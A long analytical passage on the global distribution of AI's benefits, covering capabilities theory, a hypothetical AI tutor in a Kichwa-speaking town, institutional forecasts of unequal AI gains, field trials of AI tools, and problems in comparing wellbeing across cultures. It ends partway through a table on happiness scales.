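*Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) argues that a just society must guarantee everyone ten capabilities, up to some threshold, and that a society wrongs its citizens if it neglects one to promote the others. The ten are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment.

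Nussbaum leaves room for cultural differences in several ways. The items on her list are abstract, so Germany and the United States can set different limits on free speech. Governments must make each capability available but can't force anyone to use it. The Amish, for example, support the right to vote but think it wrong to take part in politics themselves. Nussbaum says the list gives people grounds to criticise a government, but not to impose sanctions or invade except in the gravest cases. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she adds that the list sets out basic entitlements and doesn't measure the whole quality of life in a society.

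In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) compares a "fixed and final" list of capabilities to a mausoleum. He thinks the right list depends on its purpose and on what people learn by arguing about it. Sen (2005) points out in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that India could reasonably concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health in 1947, but that access to the web later became important to all Indians. A list that philosophers had finalized in 1947 would have left out web access, and AI may create needs that are just as hard to foresee.

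Nussbaum replies that nobody can identify injustice without saying which freedoms matter, since a husband's freedom to rape his wife and a factory's freedom to pollute are also freedoms. The fact that a nation decided girls don't need schooling doesn't make the decision just.

Nussbaum and Sen agree more than this exchange suggests. Nussbaum calls her list open to revision, and Sen expects some basic capabilities to appear on every society's list. They differ mainly over whether a philosopher should propose one list for all nations or leave each public to work out its own. Neither would let a culture's leaders alone decide what belongs on the list. Sen wants the discussion to cross borders, because people who listen only to their neighbours may never notice a prejudice they all share.

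### An AI tutor in a Kichwa-speaking town

Suppose a school in a Kichwa-speaking town in Ecuador adopts an AI tutor that teaches only in Spanish, and test scores rise. Ten years later, 500 former pupils each earn $4,800 a year instead of $4,000, and rate their lives at 6.4 out of 10 instead of 6.2. Meanwhile, the share of teenagers who speak Kichwa easily has fallen from 90% to 45%, and many can no longer hold a proper conversation with their grandparents.

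| Standard | What it counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $800 more a year for each former pupil | Gain |
| Life evaluation | 0.2 points more for each former pupil | Gain, unless older people lose more |
| Ubuntu | Weaker ties between generations, but more money to help relatives | Probably a loss |
| Buen vivir | Loss of the language of local knowledge and ceremony | Loss |
| Nussbaum's list | Better schooling and job prospects, weaker family ties | Not acceptable if anyone falls below a threshold |
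| Sen's public reasoning | Whatever survives open discussion in the town and beyond | None in advance |

Whether life evaluation rises overall depends on whom the survey covers. The former pupils gain 100 points in total. If 400 grandparents each lose 0.3 points, their total loss is 120 points, but a survey of the pupils alone would show only the gain.

Sen argues that an immigrant should be free to keep her ancestral customs, which is different from saying that she ought to keep them. This distinction seems to favour the tutor, since by the same reasoning what matters is that a child in the town can choose Kichwa. But a child needs other people to speak Kichwa with, so her freedom to live in the language shrinks as other children stop speaking it.

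This gives the town a reason to decide together. A mother who keeps her son away from the tutor may cost him $800 a year, and her choice alone won't save the language. Every family could therefore sign up even if most would rather have kept Kichwa alive. High enrolment would make the tutor look popular, even though a town vote might go against it. This argument doesn't assume that cultures matter apart from the people in them.

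A tutor that taught in both languages might avoid most of the conflict. It would probably cost more per pupil, because far less Kichwa text exists to train a model on and the market is small. A company that cared only about test scores would have little reason to build one.

### Who speaks for the culture

Buen vivir shows how easily officials can take over a community's ideal. Ecuador put it into its constitution in 2008, and Bolivia did so in 2009. Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, then used the phrase in national plans while expanding mining, and in 2013 he abandoned a promise to leave the oil under Yasuní national park in the ground. *Buen vivir (good living)* argues that the modern idea grew out of both local and international debates and is not purely Indigenous. Indigenous leaders have resisted the official version. In a collection of interviews, *Proceso Constituyente y Buen Vivir*,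 Floresmilo Simbaña ties sumak kawsay directly to self-determination, which would limit what a president could do in its name.

Sen has long made a similar complaint about governments that defended censorship in the 1990s by appealing to "Asian values". He argues that calling dissidents imprisoned in Iran ambassadors of the West is a further insult to them, because they are Iranians who disagree with their rulers.

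The usual reply is that communities should decide through open local discussion. Sen quotes Nelson Mandela's recollection that chiefs and labourers alike could speak at meetings in the regent's house where he grew up. Mandela admits in the next lines, which Sen doesn't quote, that women counted as second-class citizens. Who takes part affects the outcome. India reserves a third of village council leaderships for women, and Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo found in 2004 that councils with reserved posts invested more in what women had asked for, such as drinking water. Good rules can therefore weaken the objection about elites, but local elites often control how the rules are enforced.

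Self-determination is harder to defend when it disadvantages minorities within the group. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court refused to overturn a Native American tribe's rule that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. The decision protected the tribe's self-determination but left the children of Julia Martinez, who had challenged the rule, without membership.

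Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, argued in 1992 that liberals should tolerate such groups as long as members are free to leave. Susan Okin replied ten years later that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. A girl with little schooling and no money can't use her right to leave. For that right to protect her, the Kichwa-speaking town must teach its children enough to manage elsewhere, which in Ecuador includes Spanish. The town could then demand a bilingual tutor or good Spanish lessons from human teachers, but it couldn't keep its children from learning Spanish.

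A minimum set of rights protects people who stay in their culture. Critics object that this minimum is itself a foreign standard. Nussbaum answers that respect for different ways of life depends on freedom of religion, speech and association, since without them only the dominant way of life is safe. Her answer is convincing for a short list of rights, but less so as the list grows to include details of family life or schooling on which reasonable people disagree.

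### Lowered hopes

Philosophers call learning to want little "adaptive preference", and it can affect even how people describe their own health. In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, almost half of the widowers but only 2.5% of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen argued that the widows had learned not to see their condition as something to complain about. A community that sets its own aims could likewise ask AI for far less than AI could provide.

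The research on ideal happiness is open to the same doubt. Krys and colleagues found that people idealise happiness more in countries with mild climates, less disease and fewer natural disasters, with a correlation of about 0.5. They suggest that easier surroundings made it possible for people to aim higher. But the pattern also fits the idea that people who face hardship learn to hope for less. Hardship can't explain everything, since Japan is rich and its people still favour moderate happiness.

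This objection also applies to life-satisfaction surveys, so it gives no reason to prefer them to local ideals. The floor of rights helps, because a government must provide health care and schooling even to people who say they are content without them. Discussion also helps if it includes people who have lived under other conditions. But the objection still holds above the floor, because an outsider often can't tell whether a modest ambition comes from wisdom or resignation.

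A global fund also can't use local ideals to divide money between communities. If it paid each community according to how far it fell short of its own idea of a good life, those with ambitious ideals would collect more than those with modest ones. The fund could instead divide its money by income or need and let each community choose how to spend its share. The Kichwa-speaking town might then choose a bilingual tutor, a clinic or legal title to its forest.

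## The case for spreading the technology, and whether it reaches poorer countries

Some economists and development agencies think the best way to share AI's gains is to spread cheap AI tools that suit local conditions, because some of what places like the Kichwa-speaking town lack is hard to buy. Money can pay for a clinic, but few specialists will move to a remote town, and training a new one takes more than a decade. If software could read a scan or advise a farmer as well as a specialist does, the town might gain more from the software than from its share of a fund.

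### Expertise at a falling price

*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, gives the fullest version of this argument. Poor countries have too few doctors, teachers, farm advisers and skilled officials, and training enough of them could take generations. The World Bank argues that AI can supply some of the missing expertise much sooner. It advises governments to "adopt and adapt, then advance". Adopting means using tools made elsewhere, such as a chatbot. Adapting means reworking an existing model for local languages, laws and needs. Advancing means building frontier models, which few countries can afford. The World Bank expects most of the benefit to come from adapting.

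AI tools that work in rich countries often fail elsewhere. In Nigeria, an AI tool for doctors recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from high-income countries. A tool that screens photographs for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took, because the clinics' lighting didn't match its training images. Local developers can fix such faults without building a model from scratch, since several companies let anyone download and modify their models. The Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026), a summary of its 2026 Goalkeepers Report, calls for local data, local people with the skills to shape AI tools, and tools that work in every language.

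Falling prices strengthen the case for spreading AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on standard AI tests has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At the earlier price, ten such questions a day would have cost a farmer $3, at least as much as a person at the World Bank's extreme poverty line consumes in a day. They now cost less than half a cent.

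Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about 5-fold two years later. They warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to AI's market cost. But even a 5-fold yearly fall cuts a price by 96% in two years. The bigger problem is that cheaper models don't make phones, data plans or electricity cheaper, and these may now cost the poorest users far more than the AI does.

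Software has two advantages over cash. Once developers have adapted a tool, serving another million farmers costs relatively little, whereas paying another million farmers costs as much as paying the first million. Software is also harder to take back. A donor can stop sending money, as the United States largely did in 2025, but a health ministry that has downloaded a model can go on using it. However, recipients can spend cash on whatever they need most. A free maths tutor is worth little to a girl who can't attend school because her family needs her wages.

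The Gates Foundation says decisions made in the next 12 to 18 months could determine whether AI's benefits reach people everywhere. Falling prices seem to be a reason to wait, because a country that waits two years will pay much less for the same tool. The case for hurrying is stronger for choices that are hard to reverse, such as which languages developers collect data in and whether companies keep releasing open models. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

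### Field trials

In Ghana, pupils used Rori, an AI maths tutor that works by text message on basic phones, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. They gained the equivalent of nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. A global dividend of 1% of world output would pay each person $145, which could cover 29 pupils. The pupils used Rori on top of their ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hour of maths a week.

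A badly designed AI tutor can harm learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. One group practised maths with ordinary access to GPT-4, a second used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only their books and notes. Pupils with ordinary access did 48% better than the third group on the practice problems, but 17% worse in the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. The hints version improved practice scores even more and did no measurable harm in the exam. *Verified, not generated* (2026) attributes the harm to pupils getting answers without working through the problems.

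Nicholas Otis and colleagues studied 640 small business owners in Kenya, randomly giving some an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a written business guide. The adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), but it helped owners whose businesses had been doing well and hurt those whose businesses had been doing badly. In a 2024 draft of the study, the gain was about 15% and the loss about 8%.

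*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reports that the stronger owners were more likely to carry out suggestions specific to their business, while the weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations. Generic advice could hurt a business. For example, a shopkeeper who cuts prices because a chatbot suggested it, without knowing her costs, may lose money on every sale.

An experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba had more even results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) divided customer-service workers into fifths by past performance. With an AI assistant, every group identified customers' problems faster, by between 3.9% for the best fifth and 10.9% for the middle fifth. Alibaba's assistant had one well-defined job, whereas the Kenyan owners had to judge open-ended advice for themselves. *Verified, not generated* likewise finds across other studies that AI tends to narrow gaps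 when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or does a task reliably, and to widen them when users must decide what to trust. If so, a tool adapted to one task is a safer choice than a general chatbot for people with little schooling, although the chatbot is much easier to adopt.

The evidence is still limited. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. None of the four trials above compared the tool with a cash payment of the same value, so they can't show that spreading technology does more good than sending money.

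### Three things to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that a rich country or an AI company could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money.

Development resources include computing power, data, technical training and knowledge of how to train a model. For example, a rich country could pay for computer time so that researchers in Ghana could build a model for Twi, a widely spoken Ghanaian language. This kind of sharing does the most to make a country independent of foreign suppliers, but it could also speed up an arms race. A state that is far behind may not try to compete, but if sharing brings it close to the leader, it has more reason to race and to cut corners on safety. This risk is much greater when sharing with a major rival than with a country like Ghana.

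People can use finished AI systems through an app, a paid connection that lets other software use the model, or an open model that anyone can download. By January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT and its main competitors. A government could also give other countries AI tools that defend hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks, which would also protect its own country from attacks that spread across borders. But some capable systems could help people carry out attacks or make biological weapons. If an open model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

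Money is the most flexible thing to share, and it gives nobody a dangerous capability. It could come from a share of company profits or tax revenue, and be paid directly to people or through an international body such as the UN's proposed fund for AI. But a donor can threaten to withhold it to get its way on other matters, and a country that plans its budget around the payments may end up more vulnerable if they stop than if they had never begun.

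Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk options, such as paying for basic digital infrastructure and for AI applications that serve development goals. They also acknowledge that deliberate sharing may be unnecessary because markets might spread the benefits by themselves. Software spreads more easily than machinery, and companies want customers in growing economies.

### Whether the gains spread by default

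AI has spread quickly. According to the World Bank, lower-income countries began to use the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones, electricity about 40 years after and computers about 20 years after. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, but low-income countries are much further behind. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income ones. Most people in low-income countries are not online, so the share of their whole population using ChatGPT was even smaller.

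A technology can reach a poor country quickly without being widely used there. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, whose research UNDP draws on, found that over the past two centuries new technologies reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how much people used them grew. In their model, these two changes explain about 80% of the divergence in income between the two groups since 1820.

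Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have tried to forecast how unequal AI's gains will be. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, begin with an estimate of how much AI will raise American productivity over ten years, 1.5% in a low case and 4.3% in a high one. They then scale it for each region:

region's gain = US gain × (region's preparedness × exposure) / (US preparedness × exposure) × access

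Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect most. Preparedness is an IMF index of a country's digital infrastructure, skills, capacity for innovation and regulation. Access equals 1 if a region can freely obtain chips, data and models, as the main scenarios assume. In services and construction, the United States has an exposure of 0.67 and a preparedness of 0.77, while the figures for low-income countries are 0.47 and 0.35. Multiplying exposure by preparedness gives 0.52 for the United States and 0.16 for low-income countries, so productivity in this sector rises a little under a third as much in low-income countries as in the United States.

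Cerutti and colleagues feed these gains into a simulation of the world economy, in which companies invest, countries trade, and prices and exchange rates adjust. The table gives the effect on each region's GDP after ten years.

| Region | Preparedness | GDP gain, low case | GDP gain, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
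| European Union and Switzerland | 0.68 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 0.64 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world, mainly low-income | 0.35 | 0.7% | 2.2% |

Cerutti and colleagues conclude that the effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. The table supports this most clearly for the United States, which gains twice as much as the low-income group and about two and a half times as much as the rest of the world. Other advanced economies gain about 1.7 times as much as the low-income group. If export controls or other barriers cut poorer countries' access to 0.5, the American gain would be more than three times theirs. Raising each poorer country's preparedness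 to the best level in its group would narrow the gap but not close it.

These differences are small compared with the inequality that already exists. If a person on $60,000 a year gains 5.4% and a person on $1,000 gains 2.7%, the ratio of their incomes rises from 60 to almost 62. But the model doesn't include unemployment or foreign ownership of companies, so it leaves out two of the main ways the Philippines could lose from AI: call-centre workers who can't find other jobs, and profits that go to shareholders abroad.

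*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a study from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, examines whether AI has already raised output. It uses growth between 2022 and 2023 in 16 industries across 56 economies. Industries that depend on knowledge pulled ahead of others most in the countries best prepared to use AI, as expected if AI was having this effect. The pattern held after accounting for the use of robots. But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and few companies had reorganised their work around AI a year later, so the pattern may have another cause, such as the way economies recovered from the pandemic.

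UNDP's report on a possible "Next Great Divergence" describes a capability gap, which lets richer countries gain more from AI, and a vulnerability gap, which leaves poorer countries less able to cope with disruption. Countries such as Viet Nam and the Philippines have less money than rich ones to retrain people who lose their jobs. UNDP expects countries to diverge by default, but says governments can prevent this by investing in skills, internet access and good regulation. Its ranking of countries' readiness uses the same IMF index as the other two studies, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

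### Jobs at risk and jobs improved

The outlook for jobs is more hopeful. In a press release, the World Bank (2026) reported that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could make another 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group significantly more productive, compared with 18.7% in the richer group. Poorer countries therefore have 3.6 jobs that AI could improve for each one it could replace, while rich countries have 1.3.

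These percentages describe what AI could do to a job, but a nurse whose clinic has no electricity can't use it to become more productive. By the same figures, AI would have little effect on almost four-fifths of jobs in poorer countries. Many of those jobs are in farming, street trading and other manual work, where chatbots would neither replace workers nor help them much. A national average can also hide heavy losses in one industry. Call centres and back offices provide many of the better-paid jobs open to people like Lorna, so the Philippines could lose a small share of its jobs but a larger share of its middle-class incomes.

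The World Bank is optimistic in tone, and its chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls AI a "lifeline" for developing economies. The IMF, BIS and UNDP warn in their studies that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. They disagree less about the facts than this suggests, because Gill compares poor countries with AI to the same countries without it, while the other three compare poor countries with rich ones. A country whose output rises by 2.7% while American output rises by 5.4% gains but still falls behind. The organisations' aims also differ, since the World Bank lends to governments and wants them to adopt the technology, while UNDP is calling for international cooperation to keep the gap from widening.

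The World Bank also expects AI's productivity benefits to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones if adoption continues on its present course. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to slower adoption in developing countries. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises annual growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing countries would still be catching up, but more slowly. At those rates, their total output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of advanced economies, compared with 25 years without AI.

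The choice of comparison matters for policy. A utilitarian would welcome gains for poor people even if rich people gained more. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, or who expects richer countries to use their advantage to dominate others, has more reason to worry about such unequal gains.

### When low wages stop being an advantage

Countries such as South Korea and China began to grow rich by using their abundant cheap labour to make clothes and toys for export. They then used the money and experience to move into more profitable industries. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that AI could close this path to poorer countries.

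A company sends work abroad when people there will do it for less. Once a machine can do the same work, the company compares the foreign wage with the cost of the machine, which is roughly the same everywhere. If the machine is cheaper, the company uses it, and workers abroad can compete only by accepting less than the machine costs. A poor country that exported the work then earns less and can buy fewer imports, while the profits go to the machine's owners, most of whom live in rich countries. The world produces more for the same effort, so the winners could compensate the losers, but nobody can force them to do so across borders.

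Suppose an American call-centre worker costs $40,000 a year, Lorna costs $6,000, and AI can handle the same calls for $40,000. The insurer will start to replace American workers once the price of AI drops a little, but it will keep Lorna until the price has fallen by 85%. The wage gap took generations to open, but it would protect her for only about nine months if AI prices fall 13-fold a year, or about 14 months if they fall 5-fold. In practice she would have longer, because the insurer needs time to reorganise and must pay someone to check the AI's work.

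Some occupations already show early signs of this. The World Bank cites a large freelance platform where jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with the biggest losses in work that AI does easily. In India, employers advertised fewer of the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily do, especially entry-level ones. Other studies find no measurable effect on outsourcing, or suggest that AI could increase it by making foreign workers more productive.

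As robots become able to do more complicated tasks, investors may build factories in rich countries instead of poor ones, because robots save the most money where wages are high. Cerutti and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Cristian Alonso and co-authors in which better robots can reduce GDP in developing countries, especially when the robots replace unskilled workers.

Most people in poor countries don't work in export industries, but they can still be hurt if AI replaces those who do. Nearly 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. A woman who sells vegetables in Cebu isn't competing with software, and cheap AI may lower the prices of things she buys. But many of her customers work in call centres, and if they lose their jobs, she loses sales. Exports also earn the foreign currency that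 pays for fuel and medicine.

### If AI is transformative

Nearly all of these estimates assume that AI will be far less than transformative. The IMF's high case adds nearly 4% to world output over ten years, and its yearly boost to American productivity is similar to the contribution of information technology between 1995 and 2006. The BIS study's data predate most of today's systems. The World Bank's job figures cover generative AI but not the possible effects of AI-controlled robots on manual work. UNDP gives a higher estimate, suggesting that AI could add about two percentage points to yearly growth, or about 22% to output over a decade. This is still far less than the six doublings of the world economy that Bostrom and colleagues imagine.

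The same proportional gap would matter much more if AI's effects were larger. If AI doubled American output and poor countries gained half as much in percentage terms, the person on $60,000 would have $120,000 and the person on $1,000 would have $1,500. The first would then have 80 times the second's income, compared with almost 62 times in the IMF's high case. A 50% rise would still transform the poorer person's life, so the income gap could widen this much during the fastest fall in poverty in history.

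But the poorer person might not get the 50%. In the IMF's formula, having more jobs exposed to AI always increases a country's gain, because AI raises productivity and everyone stays employed. If AI can replace workers instead of assisting them, exposure also measures how much a country could lose in wages. Manual jobs would be at risk too if robots could do them. Most of the income would go to the owners of the machines, and a country that owned few of them could see its wages fall while world output grew rapidly.

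That would weaken the case for spreading tools instead of money. A business adviser on WhatsApp helps a shopkeeper only while her customers have money to spend. A free AI doctor or tutor would still be valuable, perhaps more than it is now, but it couldn't pay for rent or food. People whose labour had lost most of its value would need another source of income, and under the logarithmic function, providing it would reduce rich countries' wellbeing only slightly.

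Even very capable AI would reach some people slowly. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and almost nine in ten ten-year-olds there can't read a simple text. Voice-based tools could help children who can't read, but somebody has to supply the power and the phones. For Malawi, which has few office jobs to lose, electricity and inexpensive tools for clinics and farms may be the most useful help for now. The Philippines is better connected and has more to gain from adopting AI quickly, but it may need money for displaced call-centre workers long before Malawi does.

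## Can wellbeing be compared across people and cultures?

A fund choosing between electricity for clinics in Malawi and payments to displaced call-centre workers in the Philippines must judge which group would gain more from the money. This is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person is better off or gains more than another. People make such comparisons every day, as when a nurse decides which patient is in more pain. But many twentieth-century economists thought that no evidence could support them, and researchers still disagree about how much evidence surveys have provided.

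### Robbins and Arrow

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. What Lorna buys shows that she prefers rice to bread, but not whether she enjoys a meal more than a customer in Ohio does. In 1938 Robbins retold a story in which a British official told a Brahmin that everyone's happiness counts equally. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disliked the answer but thought no experiment could refute it. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, provided economists admitted this was an ethical assumption.

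Many economists went further and stopped comparing people's wellbeing. They called a change an improvement only if it made someone better off and nobody worse off. By this test, automating Lorna's job without compensating her is neither better nor worse than not automating it, whether the software saves 1,000 people $6 each or cures a million people of malaria.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that a group can decide little on such terms. Suppose the Kichwa-speaking town votes on how to spend its share of a global fund. A third of the families prefer a clinic, then a bilingual tutor, then legal title to the forest. Another third prefer the tutor, then the title, then the clinic. The rest prefer the title, then the clinic, then the tutor. Two-thirds of the families prefer the clinic to the tutor, two-thirds prefer the tutor to the title, and two-thirds prefer the title to the clinic, so majority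 voting produces no overall winner.

Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet four modest conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings people hold. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, no single person's preferences may always determine the group's ranking.

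Arrow's proof depends on leaving out comparisons between people. The families' rankings don't record that those who put the clinic first might lose a child without it, while the others would only be mildly disappointed. Anyone allowed to use that information can choose the clinic. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't help if each person's feelings are on a scale that can't be compared with anyone else's. If people can be compared, some rules meet all four conditions, such as one that protects whoever would be worst off. Arrow's theorem is therefore a good reason to look for evidence about how well off people are, rather than to give up on fair decisions.

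### Harsanyi's weights and Sen's ranges

John Harsanyi, who had argued for equal weight by imagining a chooser who doesn't know which person they will be, proved a theorem in 1955 that needs no such chooser. It assumes that each person, and the planner, judges a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It also assumes that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone affected is indifferent. The planner must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

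W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u is each person's utility and a is the weight on it. The theorem is a strong argument for adding people's utilities together, but it doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of Lorna's utilities by ten wouldn't change any of her choices, but it would make her count ten times as much in an unweighted sum. Harsanyi thought people could put utilities into common units by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes. He thought people's psychology was similar enough for this to work, but the Brahmin might have done the exercise and still not changed his mind.

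Sen argued that comparisons can be useful without being exact. Suppose a policy gives A 2 units of wellbeing and takes 1 unit from B. The policy does good overall if B's unit is worth less than twice as much as A's. Someone who is sure only that neither unit is worth more than one and a half times the other can therefore approve the policy, but someone who thinks B's unit might be worth three of A's can't. Sen's own example was the burning of Rome. A person could doubt every precise comparison and still conclude that the Romans lost more than Nero gained.

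The same method shows which verdicts about Lorna are secure. When everyone's units counted equally, her loss outweighed the $6 savings of up to about 7,000 customers. If a planner knows only that a customer's unit is worth between half and twice as much as Lorna's, then whatever the exact value, the policy does harm with fewer than about 3,500 customers and good with more than about 13,900. Between those numbers, the planner can't tell which. Better evidence about how people's lives go would narrow the gap, and the most direct way to look for it is to ask them.

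### How a life becomes a number

A survey collects scores, and a score depends both on how well a person's life is going and on how that person grades it. Researchers call the way a person turns how they feel about their life into a number "scale use". The simplest version is a straight line:

score = shift + stretch × wellbeing

Suppose true wellbeing runs from 0 to 100, and the score people report is their shift plus their stretch times their true wellbeing. People in country A have a shift of 0 and a stretch of 0.1, so they use the whole scale from 0 to 10. People in country B think it ungrateful to give their own life less than 5, so they have a shift of 5 and a stretch of 0.05. If true wellbeing is 60 in both countries, people in A report 6 and people in B report 8. If it then rises by 20 in both, scores rise by two points in A but only one in B. A difference in shift distorts comparisons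 of levels, while a difference in stretch distorts comparisons of both levels and gains.

*Identification Strategies in Survey Response Using Vignettes* (Corrado and Weeks, 2010) shows that if living in Denmark affects both how satisfied people are and how they grade their satisfaction, their answers about their own lives reveal only the combined effect. More interviews of the same kind can't separate the two effects. That takes extra information, such as people's ratings of something that is the same for everyone.

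Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, collected such ratings with "calibration questions", which have the same correct answer for every respondent. If two people rate the darkness of the same grey circle as 40 and 60 out of 100, they differ in how they use numbers. In a sample of about 3,350 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, they found substantial differences in scale use, which were related to demographic characteristics. Averaging over a group cancels out random differences but not those that vary with age or education. These online workers are a narrow group, though, and probably differ less from one another than from farmers in Malawi.

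### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues proposed another kind of common object, the anchoring vignette. This is a short description of an invented person, whom all respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Suppose researchers describe John, whose wellbeing is 40, and Carry, whose wellbeing is 80. People in country A rate John 4 and Carry 8, while people in country B, who grade more generously, rate them 7 and 9. People in A rate their own lives 6 and people in B rate theirs 8, which in both cases is halfway between John and Carry. Measured against the same two people, the countries are equally well off. With John alone, researchers could correct for a difference in shift between the two countries' ratings but would miss the difference in stretch.

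The method depends on two assumptions. The first, vignette equivalence, is that respondents everywhere picture the same life when they read about John. This fails if Danes imagine him with a generous pension and Italians imagine him without one. The second, response consistency, is that respondents rate John by the same standard they use for themselves. If modest people rate themselves low but judge strangers kindly, the correction will make them seem worse off than they are.

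*Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues, 2011) used descriptions of two people, John and Carry, in a survey of 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. John is 63 and still grieving for his wife. He sees his ten grandchildren regularly, has no money for extras and has stopped work because of heart problems. Carry is a 72-year-old widow with painful arthritis. She owns her house, has €1,100 a month and plays bridge with a large circle of friends.

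More than 90% of Danes said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their own lives, compared with slightly over 60% of Italians. But Danes also rated Carry's life generously, with nearly 80% thinking she would be satisfied or very satisfied, compared with fewer than 40% of the French. The table ranks the countries before and after correction, holding constant health, wealth, family circumstances and other characteristics.

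| Rank | Uncorrected | Corrected with vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denmark | Netherlands |
| 2 | Sweden | Sweden |
| 3 | Netherlands | France |
| 4 | Belgium | Spain |
| 5 | Germany | Denmark |
| 6 | Spain | Germany |
| 7 | Poland | Belgium |
| 8 | France | Poland |
| 9 | Czech Republic | Italy |
| 10 | Italy | Czech Republic |

The correction shrank the gap between Denmark and Italy from 1.08 to 0.13 on the model's scale, too small to distinguish from zero. Denmark, Germany, Belgium, Poland and Italy are effectively tied in the corrected ranking. Angelini and colleagues also estimated how people would answer if they used another country's standards. On the Danish scale, more than 95% of respondents in every country would call themselves satisfied. On the Italian scale, about 60% of Polish respondents would.

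The tests of the two assumptions are encouraging but weak. About 92% of respondents rated Carry's life consistently with the overall order, which puts her above John. But people in one country could imagine both lives as much harder than people elsewhere do and still rank them in the same order. Czechs were twice as likely as Swedes to think John satisfied, even though Sweden has the more generous welfare state. This is better evidence, because it suggests that respondents were probably not just picturing local benefits. To check response consistency, Angelini and colleagues narrowed the sample to respondents who resembled John more and more closely. The correlation between respondents' ratings of themselves and of John rose from 0.09 to 0.80, but by then very few respondents were left.

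The corrected ranking also correlates more strongly with the UN's Human Development Index (0.90 instead of 0.58). This is limited support for the correction, because the index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, may not measure how well people's lives go.

Shorter vignettes about one part of life leave respondents less to imagine. In *Satisfaction with Life and Its Domains among Older Individuals across European Countries*, Bonsang and van Soest (2011) asked people to rate, for example, how satisfied Jim would be with his income if he had a wife, two children and €1,500 a month, adjusted for local prices. Their preliminary results for 2,486 retired or otherwise non-working people aged 65 and over also show that correcting for differences in how people use the rating scale substantially changes the comparison between countries. Neither study included anyone outside Europe.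 Respondents from a wider range of cultures would be more likely to imagine different lives from the same words.

### A proof that rankings can flip

Average happiness would be hard to rank even if everyone used the answer scale in the same way. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, the economists Bond and Lang (2019) start from the fact that most happiness questions offer a few broad answers. Here is one of their examples.

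| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
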